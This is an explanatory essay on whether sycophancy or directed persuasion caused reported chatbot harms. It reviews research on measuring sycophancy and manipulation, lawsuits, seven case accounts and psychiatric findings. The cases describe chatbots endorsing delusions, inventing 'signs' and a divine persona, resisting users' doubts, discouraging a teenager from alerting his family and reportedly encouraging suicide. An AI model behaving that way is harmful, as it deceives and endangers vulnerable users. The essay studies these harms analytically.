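# Did agreeable chatbots or persuasive ones cause the reported harms to users?

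## What does it mean to say that agreement, not persuasion, caused the harm?

Between 2023 and 2025, journalists, lawyers and doctors reported a growing number of people who came to harm during long conversations with chatbots. Some became certain that they had made a historic discovery or had seen through the surface of reality. Others withdrew from family and friends in favour of the chatbot, and some killed themselves. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases of delusion by the Human Line Project, which collects such reports, and press accounts that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

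One explanation for these harms is agreement, meaning that the chatbots flattered users and endorsed whatever they brought to the conversation. The competing explanation is that the chatbots changed users' minds through persuasion, a skill that laboratories and regulators had already begun to worry about. The two explanations call for different remedies, since limiting how well a model can argue may do nothing about a model that simply agrees.

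An invented exchange shows how hard it can be to tell agreement from persuasion. A woman tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked in, and that she thinks they are reading her private messages. The chatbot replies that her instincts are sharp, that the silence fits a pattern, and that she should start writing down what they do.

This could be called agreement, because she supplied the suspicion and the chatbot repeated it with praise. It could also be called persuasion, because she arrived with a guess about one awkward moment and left with a "pattern" and a plan. Choosing between the two descriptions requires more exact terms.

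### Terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. A chatbot lets people converse with such a model, and a companion chatbot is one a company has built to act as a friend, partner or character. Because each new reply continues the whole conversation so far, a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, which is called self-consistency.

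Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge general collection, then train it on written examples of requests and good answers. Usually, they then train it on human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model towards replies that people, or a second model that imitates their choices, rate highly. If raters like replies that agree with them, this stage can strengthen the model's tendency to agree, and many researchers blame it for that tendency. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, having found the tendency largely in place before the feedback stage in three openly documented models.

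Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Validation is a single reply that endorses what the user already believes, feels or plans. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes between endorsing a fact, a judgement and a feeling. A reply can also endorse the user as a person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm a user's actions and self-image, and reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than human respondents did.

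Not all validation is sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply counts as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards that cue, and the move sacrifices accuracy, caution or needed correction. The invented reply meets all three conditions because it asserts a pattern from one silence. A reply that called the moment upsetting and asked what else might explain it would have acknowledged her feeling without that sacrifice. Li and colleagues have tried their rule on only 48 items, so it is uncertain how well it works on harder cases.

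Persuasion has a wide and a narrow sense, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the wide sense. It defines persuasive output as output likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change" their beliefs, preferences or behaviour, and lists flattery and sycophancy among the features that help a model persuade. It also gives an example of persuasion by a system that need not have been designed to persuade, the suicide of a Belgian man after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged it. Under this definition, validating a belief reinforces it and so counts as persuasion, which means it makes no sense to ask which of the two caused the harm.

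The question is meaningful only if "persuasion" has its narrow sense of moving someone towards a position the speaker has chosen in advance. The word has that sense from here on unless otherwise noted. Experiments on persuasion usually assign the speaker such a position. For example, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and measured how far people moved towards it. They use "manipulation" for the harmful part of persuasion, which works by bypassing a person's reasoning.

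A model's ability to persuade is also easy to confuse with its tendency to try. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Persuasive ability is therefore how far a model can shift people's views when someone sets it to do so. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so how often a model tries to manipulate people is not a reliable measure of how well it succeeds.

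A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against plain evidence. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more confident in such a belief, often a grandiose one. "AI psychosis" is the press term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) examines the concept's limits. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other people or makes stopping distressing. It need not involve any false belief, so an explanation for delusions may not explain dependence.

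### Whose direction, whose material?

Even with these definitions the invented exchange stays ambiguous, because a single reply does not reveal what the chatbot would have written to a different user. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, build their measure of sycophancy on exactly that comparison. They take one question, attach a hint that leans towards an answer, then attach the opposite hint, and count how often the model gives that answer each time:

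S = log₁₀ [ (P(answer | hint towards it) + τ) / (P(answer | hint away from it) + τ) ]

Here P is the share of prompts on which the model gives the answer, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user leans towards it. On moral disputes taken from Reddit, the averages for six models ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52, or about 3.3 times as often, for Mistral Large 3. Bhalla and Gligorić allowed the models only one-word answers to single prompts, so the scores don't measure what happens over weeks of conversation.

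The same comparison works on the invented exchange. If the woman had written that she was sure her colleagues were *not* reading her messages, a sycophantic chatbot would have praised her level head, while a chatbot trying to make her suspicious would have found a pattern anyway. Reversing her belief distinguishes the two cases by showing who set the direction. It does not settle who supplied the material, and the chatbot supplied both the pattern and the written record. Someone who blames agreement will therefore point to who set the direction, while someone who blames persuasion will point to who supplied the material.

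### The claim as an argument

The claim that agreement rather than persuasion did the damage usually supports a conclusion about policy. A persuasion limit is any rule, test threshold or training choice meant to cap a model's ability to change minds. The argument then runs:

1. The reported harms came about through validation.
2. Validation reflects a disposition, not a skill.
3. Persuasion limits restrain a skill.
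4. So persuasion limits would have missed the harms.

The claim that the harms came about through validation is partly about what happened and partly about what validation can cause. Case records and surviving chat logs help establish what happened, because they can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced the dangerous idea. Formal models and experiments can help show whether agreement has a strong enough effect to cause such harm. In one such experiment, reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a popular chatbot's ordinary replies raised people's confidence on a puzzle without bringing them closer to the answer. Claims about dependence and self-harm need separate evidence. Even if a harm came about through validation, it might have happened without it, because the chatbot may have validated a belief that was going to harden anyway.

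Researchers who measure models tend to class sycophancy as a disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists it among the propensities, beside stereotyping and toxicity, and notes that both too much and too little of many propensities do harm. That fits agreement, since a chatbot that contradicted every user would be useless. If agreement were merely a lack of skill, more capable models should resist pressure better, but *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) does not support that prediction. OpenAI's o3 gave way to false pressure in 18.0 per cent of cases, compared with 13.0 per cent for the less capable GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 already accepted claims so readily that it had little room to agree further.

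The premise about limits depends on what the rules and the laboratories' tests measure, and it is weaker than it looks because models can also be disposed to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) counts attempts to persuade, not successes, and finds that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when told to persuade, tried to do so on a majority of plainly harmful topics. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) also counts attempts, but tests how often a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tried to talk simulated users into claims they doubted without being told to. Pushing the model's internal activity towards sycophancy did not reliably raise the count, and lowered it slightly on several kinds of topic, as one would expect of a model that sides with a doubter. Training it on honest arguments about harmless subjects had a much larger effect, raising the rate of attempts to promote conspiracy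 claims from 23 to 59 per cent.

So a limit could restrict attempts to persuade as well as the ability to persuade, and a law could address results. Chang and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as covering systems that manipulate in effect, whatever their objective. On that reading, a rule about manipulation might apply to a sycophantic chatbot that a test of persuasive skill would not flag.

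The conclusion also needs an assumption that the four steps leave out, namely that a less skilful model would have agreed just as harmfully.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

The harm may have had causes other than validation and directed persuasion. Some chatbots may have used tactics that keep a user attached, such as declaring affection or objecting when the user tries to leave. A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said may have carried an early mistake forward for weeks. Safeguards that should recognise a crisis and point the user to human help may have failed. Some users may already have been falling ill. The entries in the table are deductions from what each explanation claims, not findings.

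| Explanation | Who introduces the harmful idea? | What does the chatbot do when the user doubts? | Do abler models do worse? | Which remedy would work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The user | Endorses the doubt as readily as it endorsed the idea | Not because of ability alone; training to please matters more | Training and testing against sycophancy |
| Directed persuasion | The chatbot, or it steers the user's idea to a fixed end | Argues against the doubt | Yes | A cap on persuasive ability, or removal of the goal |
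| Attachment tactics | Either; the chatbot supplies the talk of a bond | Appeals to the relationship and prolongs the talk | Only if the company also aims for longer use | Product rules on claimed feelings, farewells and time spent |
| Self-consistency | Either, early in the conversation | Defends what it wrote before | Unclear; a longer memory could help or hurt | Fresh conversations, or a check by a model that has not seen the earlier talk |
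| Failed safeguards | Usually the user, who discloses a crisis or a plan | Misses the opening to bring in outside help | No, if recognition of crises improves with ability | Crisis detection, refusals and referral to people |
| Illness already under way | The user, before or outside the chat | Makes little difference either way | No | Medical care and earlier recognition by others |

The best test seems to be how the chatbot responds when the user doubts her belief. If the woman writes the next morning that she was probably just tired, a purely validating chatbot will tell her that rest helps, while a persuading one will warn her not to talk herself out of what she saw. The reply is harder to interpret if she asks instead whether she is going mad. "No, your mind is clear" looks like persuasion because it pushes back against her doubt, but it also flatters her by protecting her self-image,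 and a chatbot with no view about her colleagues could produce it. Interpreting a log in which a chatbot talks a user out of second thoughts therefore requires looking closely at what the user was asking for.

### Why "rather than" may be a false choice

All the explanations in the table can apply to the same conversation. An oncoming illness may produce the user's suspicion, and validation may strengthen it. Self-consistency may then sustain it after the user begins to doubt it, while the appeal of the chatbot's company may keep the conversation going long enough for the other factors to have an effect. Each would be a cause in the sense that removing it might have changed the outcome.

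Persuasive skill can also work through agreement. A crude chatbot only tells a user that she is right, while a more skilled one also gives her plausible reasons to think so. In the formal model of Chandra and colleagues, the simulated chatbot aims only to validate the user in each round, yet it can make some users certain of something false just by choosing which true facts to present. They compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. A chatbot with wider knowledge has more facts to choose from, and a better sense of which ones will convince the user helps it choose.

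Flattery may in turn make people more open to argument, as El-Sayed and colleagues suppose when they list it as a source of trust. One experiment that measured both gives that idea little support. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, assigned 616 British participants either to a control group that only recorded their views or to a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold one of these positions or gave it none. Sycophancy occurred in 87 to 98 per cent of conversations. It was associated with participants feeling more strongly that the model was on their side and was persuasive, but not with any actual change in their opinions. Opinions did shift towards the position the model held. When the model had no assigned position, they shifted by about 0.4 points on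 an 11-point scale towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough.

That last result complicates both accounts, since a model without instructions to take a side still shifted people in one direction while agreeing with nearly all of them. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker than the headline suggests, because very few conversations without it were available for comparison and the researchers observed sycophancy rather than assigning it. Ten minutes on a political topic also differs greatly from weeks spent discussing a private conviction, where the harm is the hardening of a belief the user already holds.

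## What happened in the reported cases, and did the chatbots cause it?

Most of the evidence about these conversations comes from people with a stake in them. In a few cases a newspaper read the transcript and printed parts of it. More often, lawyers for the user or the family quote passages that help their case in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and the company responds with passages that help its own. Judges have mostly ruled on whether a suit may go ahead, which they can allow without deciding whether the allegations are true. As of November 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of the seven cases below.

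### Seven cases

The Belgian man whose suicide El-Sayed and colleagues cite was a health researcher in his thirties who died in early 2023. He had been talking to Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. La Libre, which broke the story, called him Pierre to protect his family. His widow told the paper that he had grown desperate about climate change over about two years. She also said that he was the one who offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet. Eliza went along with it. In messages that she shared with the paper, Eliza also told him that he loved it more than his wife, that his family was dead, and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. The published messages show no real objection, and nobody has reported that he doubted what Eliza told him. Thomas Rianlan, a co-founder of Chai, told the magazine Vice that his company had tuned the model to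 be more emotional, fun and engaging.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother mainly alleges that he was harmed by attachment to a character, not by a false belief. He raised suicide himself, in a chat that the New York Times published. The character, modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, told him not to talk like that and said that it would die if it lost him. This objection appealed to their romance and did not direct him to anyone else. His mother's lawyers allege that the character later returned to the subject of suicide. In the final exchange, which *Rethinking AI Psychosis* also reports, it asked him to "please come home". A character continuing a love scene might have written those words to any user, but they were dangerous here because he had already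 talked about suicide, and the system did not connect the two.

*Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) summarises the account that Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, gave the New York Times. Torres asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that reality is a kind of computer program. The chatbot told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls put into false systems to wake them from within. It reportedly encouraged him to give up prescribed medication, take more of another drug and cut off his family and friends, which he did. Simulation theory doesn't require any of these steps, so the advice is hard to describe as mere agreement.

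When Torres grew suspicious, the chatbot wrote, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry," and suggested that he contact the newspaper. This confession is poor evidence that the chatbot had a plan to manipulate him, because a chatbot that goes along with its user may confess when accused as readily as it flatters a user who believes it.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old man from Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days and that he had no earlier mental illness. Brooks let the New York Times read his transcript. It began with a question about pi and a layman's remark that mathematicians seemed to describe a four-dimensional world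 in two dimensions. ChatGPT praised the remark, developed it into a theory and suggested uses for it, including one that would threaten the security of the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing the theory after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which said it was almost certainly false. ChatGPT then conceded that Gemini was right.

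Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes, a law firm that summarised the complaint. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents' lawyers say that he raised suicide first and that ChatGPT then endorsed his despair. "It relentlessly validated everything that Adam said," one of them told PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT advised him on how to end his life, which would go well beyond validation.

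One exchange in the complaint is especially hard to explain as agreement. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone in his family might find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and offered their conversation as the place where someone would really see him. If the lawyers quoted the exchange fairly, the chatbot opposed a wish that might have saved his life.

OpenAI's lawyers gave a different account in a court filing, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both accounts may be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful replies in between. The full transcripts would show what ChatGPT said before and after each referral, but OpenAI filed them under seal.

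Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had posted videos of his chats online, so part of the surviving record is what he chose to publish. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his estate's complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. The article says in one place that the chatbot validated his central belief, that his mother was spying on him, and in another that the chatbot told him she was.

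Those two descriptions give opposite accounts of who led whom, and the quoted excerpts don't settle it. The estate's own lawyers describe it as a world he "was more than ready to believe". According to the Wall Street Journal, he once asked ChatGPT to assess his state of mind, and it put his risk of delusion near zero.

Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is the most useful of the complaints because it quotes his chats at length and dates most of them. In February 2025, during a manic episode, he got into an altercation on a flight, and the airline diverted the plane and had him removed. On 1 March he wrote to GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, that he believed he was "the son of man" but could not really believe it. It answered that he might be going through a spiritual calling. When he said he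 worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion", it replied that doubt was "part of the journey".

The chatbot soon contributed ideas of its own. When Lines found it suspicious that American Express had recorded his call, the chatbot first explained that large financial institutions do this routinely. It then suggested that institutions might be "reacting to something divine within you" and told him to watch for patterns. By 12 March it was plainly agreeing that he was the Son of Man. On 21 March it wrote in the voice of Jesus and promised to appear to him in person. The lawyers say that Lines began an exchange the next day by addressing it as Jesus. They don't quote the message it was answering on the 21st, and that message may have invited it to speak as Jesus.

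On 22 March Lines wrote, "This is false. This is GPT manipulation." To prove that it was real, the chatbot claimed to remember him once carving a word into something. He attempted suicide on 28 March. In the messages the lawyers quote, the chatbot approved of his decision and told him that people would carry on unaffected. In January it had told him to see a doctor or dentist about a coated tongue, so it was capable of referring him to professionals. The complaint quotes no similar advice from before the attempt about his state of mind.

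The complaint also shows why readers should be careful with such filings. Its opening pages include one of the chatbot's most damaging replies, "Then come", in the account of the day of the attempt, but its detailed chronology dates that reply to 23 March, five days earlier.

| Case | Who raised the dangerous idea? | What did the chatbot endorse? | What did it add? | Did it object? | What happened when the user doubted? | Where do the facts come from? |
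|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre | He did | His bargain to die for the planet | Talk of love, a dead family and a shared paradise | Not in the published messages | No reports of doubt | His widow and messages she shared with a newspaper |
| Setzer | He did | The romance and his wish to "come home" | A character that could not live without him | Yes, in character, without pointing to help | The case does not turn on a belief | Published chats, complaint |
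| Torres | He asked about simulation theory | The theory | His role as a "Breaker", advice on drugs and isolation | No reports of it | It "confessed" to manipulation | His account and chats, through the press |
| Brooks | ChatGPT, from his casual remark | The remark, then the theory | The breakthrough and its uses | Only after Gemini had rejected the theory | It reassured him more than 50 times | Transcript read by a newspaper, complaint |
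| Raine | He did | His despair, his parents allege | Advice on suicide and discouragement from alerting his family, they allege | Yes, more than 100 times, OpenAI says | It opposed his wish for someone to stop him, they allege | Complaint, company's answer, sealed transcripts |
| Soelberg | Unclear | His suspicion of his mother | Computer chips and assassins, his estate alleges | Little sign of it in the published excerpts | It put his risk of delusion near zero | Videos he posted, press, complaints |
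| Lines | He did, with doubts | That he was the Son of Man | The voice of Jesus, "signs" in ordinary events | Briefly, about the recorded call | It called doubt part of the journey, then offered "proof" | Complaint quoting chats |

In five of the seven cases, the user supplied the dangerous idea or at least its subject. Brooks supplied much less, and the record is unclear for Soelberg. When users raised doubts, the chatbots mostly resisted them instead of agreeing, which fits less neatly with the explanation that agreeable chatbots caused the harm.

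Brooks was asking for reassurance, so a reply that he was perfectly sane could still be flattery. But Lines's message of 22 March flatly accused the chatbot and did not ask for comfort. Torres also challenged ChatGPT, and in his case it gave in completely. Neither a fixed aim nor simple agreement explains the replies to both Lines and Torres. With Lines, the chatbot may have been staying in the role of Jesus that it had already begun to play, which would make consistency with its own earlier replies part of the explanation.

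### What the courts have decided

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. A review by George Mason University (2026) notes that the ruling also allowed the court to treat the app as a product under liability law. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, leaving open whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

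The California cases have moved more slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined twelve suits against OpenAI, including those brought by the Raines, Brooks and the bank that represents Adams's estate. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines and the bank opposed it. The judge paused all twelve suits until another judge could take charge of them. In August the new judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so the cases were still at an early stage.

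Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that suit because the state courts already had the Adams case. Seeborg refused in April 2026, noting that what caused Adams's death and what caused Soelberg's suicide are not necessarily the same question. Lines filed his suit on 1 July 2026. It makes seven claims, including product liability and negligence, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. Torres is not among the plaintiffs in the joined cases, and no widely reported suit followed Pierre's death.

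Plaintiffs are still filing new lawsuits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October.

OpenAI made its fullest defence in the Raine case. Its lawyers said that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. They cited Raine's statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. They also argued that any harm came wholly or partly from his own "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product, as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

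The argument from misuse differs from the argument about earlier illness because OpenAI accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the conversations played a part, but places the responsibility elsewhere. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has gone further in other suits, over a mass shooting in Florida, and argued that ChatGPT is not a product.

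These lawsuits are unlikely to separate the effects of agreement and persuasion cleanly, because the plaintiffs don't need to. In their petition to the Superior Court of California, they blame a combination of heightened sycophancy, stored memories of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, an insistence on keeping the conversation going and round-the-clock availability. A jury could find ChatGPT defective without saying which feature caused the harm. Business Standard notes in an overview of these suits that a harmful outcome does not by itself prove negligence. A company could also win on a point of law even if its chatbot had contributed to a death.

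### How many users are affected?

Seven cases can show what is possible but not how common it is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent sent messages that suggested heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

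Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, apply the first two figures to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time. They estimate that roughly 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning. They note that nobody outside the company has checked the figures, and that the 560,000 may have delusions linked to the chatbot or an illness unrelated to it.

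The figures are large enough to justify concern about how a chatbot answers such people. They can't show that it made anyone ill, because people who are ill or suicidal also use chatbots, and some turn to them for that reason. Showing an effect would require a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or who used one that behaved differently:

excess share = (rate among users − rate among comparable non-users) / rate among users

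Suppose that 0.06 per cent of comparable non-users would show the same signs in the same week. The rate among users, 0.07 per cent, would then be 0.01 points higher, an excess of about 80,000 of the 560,000 people. The excess would be about 480,000 if the rate among non-users were 0.01 per cent, and zero if it were 0.07 per cent. All three rates for non-users are invented, and OpenAI's figures are compatible with each of them.

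A real baseline is hard to obtain because OpenAI finds the signs by scanning messages, which it can't do for non-users. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, but the figures aren't comparable because many people with the illness would show no sign of it in a week of ordinary messages. The lower figure therefore doesn't suggest that chatbots protect anyone, and without a baseline the large absolute numbers don't prove harm.

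OpenAI could make a more useful comparison by tracking the same signs in similar users before and after a model change, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. When it published the estimates, it reported that a newer model gave unsatisfactory replies much less often, but that does not show whether fewer users became ill.

The Human Line Project, founded by Etienne Brisson, has counted almost 300 cases, but people come to the group because they already believe that a chatbot harmed them or a relative. The count therefore leaves out people who had the same kinds of conversations and were unaffected, and people who fell ill and never suspected the chatbot. It can't show how often such conversations lead to harm, or whether users with a history of illness are at greater risk.

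It is still useful as a source of detailed accounts, and several patterns in it are worth testing. Futurism reports that Brisson singled out ChatGPT's memory of personal details as especially damaging because it made users feel "seen, heard, validated". Researchers could test this by comparing conversations with the memory feature on and off.

### What doctors have found

Medical records are less affected by this selection because doctors write them for another purpose. Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most commonly worsening delusions.

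Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 0.07 per cent, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure covers ordinary users in a single week, while the Danish one covers psychiatric patients whose doctor happened to write about a chatbot. The search probably missed cases, since few doctors would have asked about chatbots routinely. But the patients were already ill, and a note that someone's delusions grew worse during heavy chatbot use does not show which came first. The start of a manic episode may itself lead someone to sleep less, talk more and spend the night with a chatbot.

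*"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), a case report by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, which the doctors read, the chatbot at first cautioned her that it could not bring him back, but later it encouraged her attempts to reach him and told her that she was not crazy. She also had other risk factors, since she was taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep. Her delusions cleared up in hospital with antipsychotic medication but returned three months later.

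Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a side effect often stop the drug, see whether the symptom goes away, and note whether it comes back when the patient resumes. The woman's case resembles this test, but before her relapse she had stopped the antipsychotic and gone back to the stimulants while continuing her heavy use of chatbots, so the report can't establish how much the chatbot contributed. It does show that a chatbot's encouragement can accompany a first episode of psychosis. Doctors examined this patient and read her chat logs, and most of the press cases lack both kinds of evidence.

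### Old delusions and a machine that answers

The sceptics' first argument is that people have long built delusions out of new technology. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described a patient who believed that a gang was controlling his mind with a machine called the Air Loom, and later patients feared the radio, the television and the internet. Sceptics argue that technology, like the rest of the surrounding culture, supplies the subject of a delusion but doesn't cause the illness that makes the patient believe it.

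*Rethinking AI Psychosis* bases this argument on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Someone can be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them because of schizophrenia, a delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease. The content is the same in each case, but the illness differs, and the treatment may too. A belief that a chatbot is divine may likewise arise in several illnesses, so grouping patients by what their delusions are about could mislead their doctors. Messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions were all familiar before chatbots, a pattern the paper describes as "old wine in new bottles".

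It also argues that the label "AI psychosis" is too broad. An earlier paper by Au Yeung's group defined the term as the onset or worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. Someone whose anxiety and insomnia worsened after such use would meet that definition without having lost touch with reality.

The usual reply is that a chatbot responds to what the user tells it. The patient with the Air Loom had to work out its operation himself, and a television does not adjust its programmes to a viewer's suspicions. Brooks's chatbot, by contrast, supplied a theory and its applications, and Lines's found signs in a recorded phone call. Au Yeung and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, in which one person comes to share another's delusion through close contact, though they doubt the comparison captures everything a chatbot does. They describe a loop in which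 the user's messages shape the replies and the replies shape the user's beliefs. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist and one of the paper's two lead authors, told the Wall Street Journal that chatbots affirm even fantastical views, which are then "amplified" in the back and forth.

This reply weakens the comparison with radios and looms, but it does not answer Jaspers's point, since a chatbot could help build the content of a delusion in someone whom illness had already made ready for one. The estate's description of Soelberg as more than ready to believe is compatible with that. Still, the content of a delusion can determine how much harm it does. Someone who believes his mother is trying to kill him is more dangerous to her than someone who believes the government is reading his post, even if the same illness underlies both beliefs.

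Au Yeung and colleagues now use the term "AI-associated psychosis" for symptoms that occurred together with chatbot use, without claiming that one caused the other. They think a recognised term could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, as adding gaming disorder to the diagnostic manuals drew attention to gaming. It would also let researchers agree on what counts as a case. But they warn that a formal diagnosis could stigmatise patients, treat a handful of anecdotes as an established syndrome, and draw attention away from harms without psychosis. The label would not cover Setzer's attachment, for example.

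The reported symptoms somewhat support the view that these cases differ from the usual illness. Au Yeung and colleagues find mostly delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech common in schizophrenia. They also note that the patients kept their interest in company but redirected it to the chatbot. However, these observations come largely from press reports, and a journalist can recognise a strange belief in a chat log much more easily than a hallucination.

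### Would it have happened anyway?

Even if experiments showed that chatbots can cause this kind of harm, someone would still have to judge what would have happened to Brooks or Raine without a chatbot. The answer may differ for whether an illness began, how severe it became and what it led the person to do.

Brooks's case is the strongest evidence that a chatbot can start a delusion. He had no psychiatric history, the transcript shows the theory growing out of a passing remark, and he stopped believing it once a different chatbot contradicted it. He talked to the chatbot for 300 hours in 21 days, more than 14 hours a day, so he can hardly have slept properly, and lack of sleep can disturb thinking. But the conversation kept him awake, so the lack of sleep was probably one way the chatbot harmed him, not a separate cause.

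Lines had a diagnosis, and his manic episode on the plane came weeks before he told GPT-4o that he might be the Son of Man. His lawyers call the chatbot "the accelerant" of his suicide attempt and don't claim that it created his illness from nothing, though they also suggest that his turn to religious questions in the preceding months followed changes to the model. Mania alone could explain why he thought he was divine, but it explains less well why he expected Jesus to arrive within days, which the chatbot had promised him. When nobody came, he grew angry and then despairing, so in his case what the chatbot added seems to have mattered more than its agreement.

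For Raine, Setzer and Pierre, the dispute is over timing and severity. OpenAI's evidence that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years, if the sealed transcripts confirm it, shows that he was at risk before he opened the app. It does not show that he would have died in April 2025 without the chatbot, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not kill themselves. Pierre's widow is sure that her husband would be alive without Eliza. She knew him better than anyone who has since written about the case, but nobody can observe what would have happened if he had never downloaded the app.

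The causes are just as mixed in other reported cases. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the New York Times article about Torres, describes a man with earlier diagnoses of serious mental illness. He became convinced that OpenAI had killed a chatbot persona called Juliet, and soon afterwards took his own life. His illness predated his belief about Juliet, but he could not have formed that belief without the chatbot.

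## In the surviving chat logs, who led whom?

With complete logs, researchers can label every message and count the labels, rather than rely on passages that lawyers and journalists select. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* for 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which had 5,067 messages.

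Some of the 19 answered an online survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. That is reasonable in a study of what delusional conversations look like, but it means the study has no comparison group.

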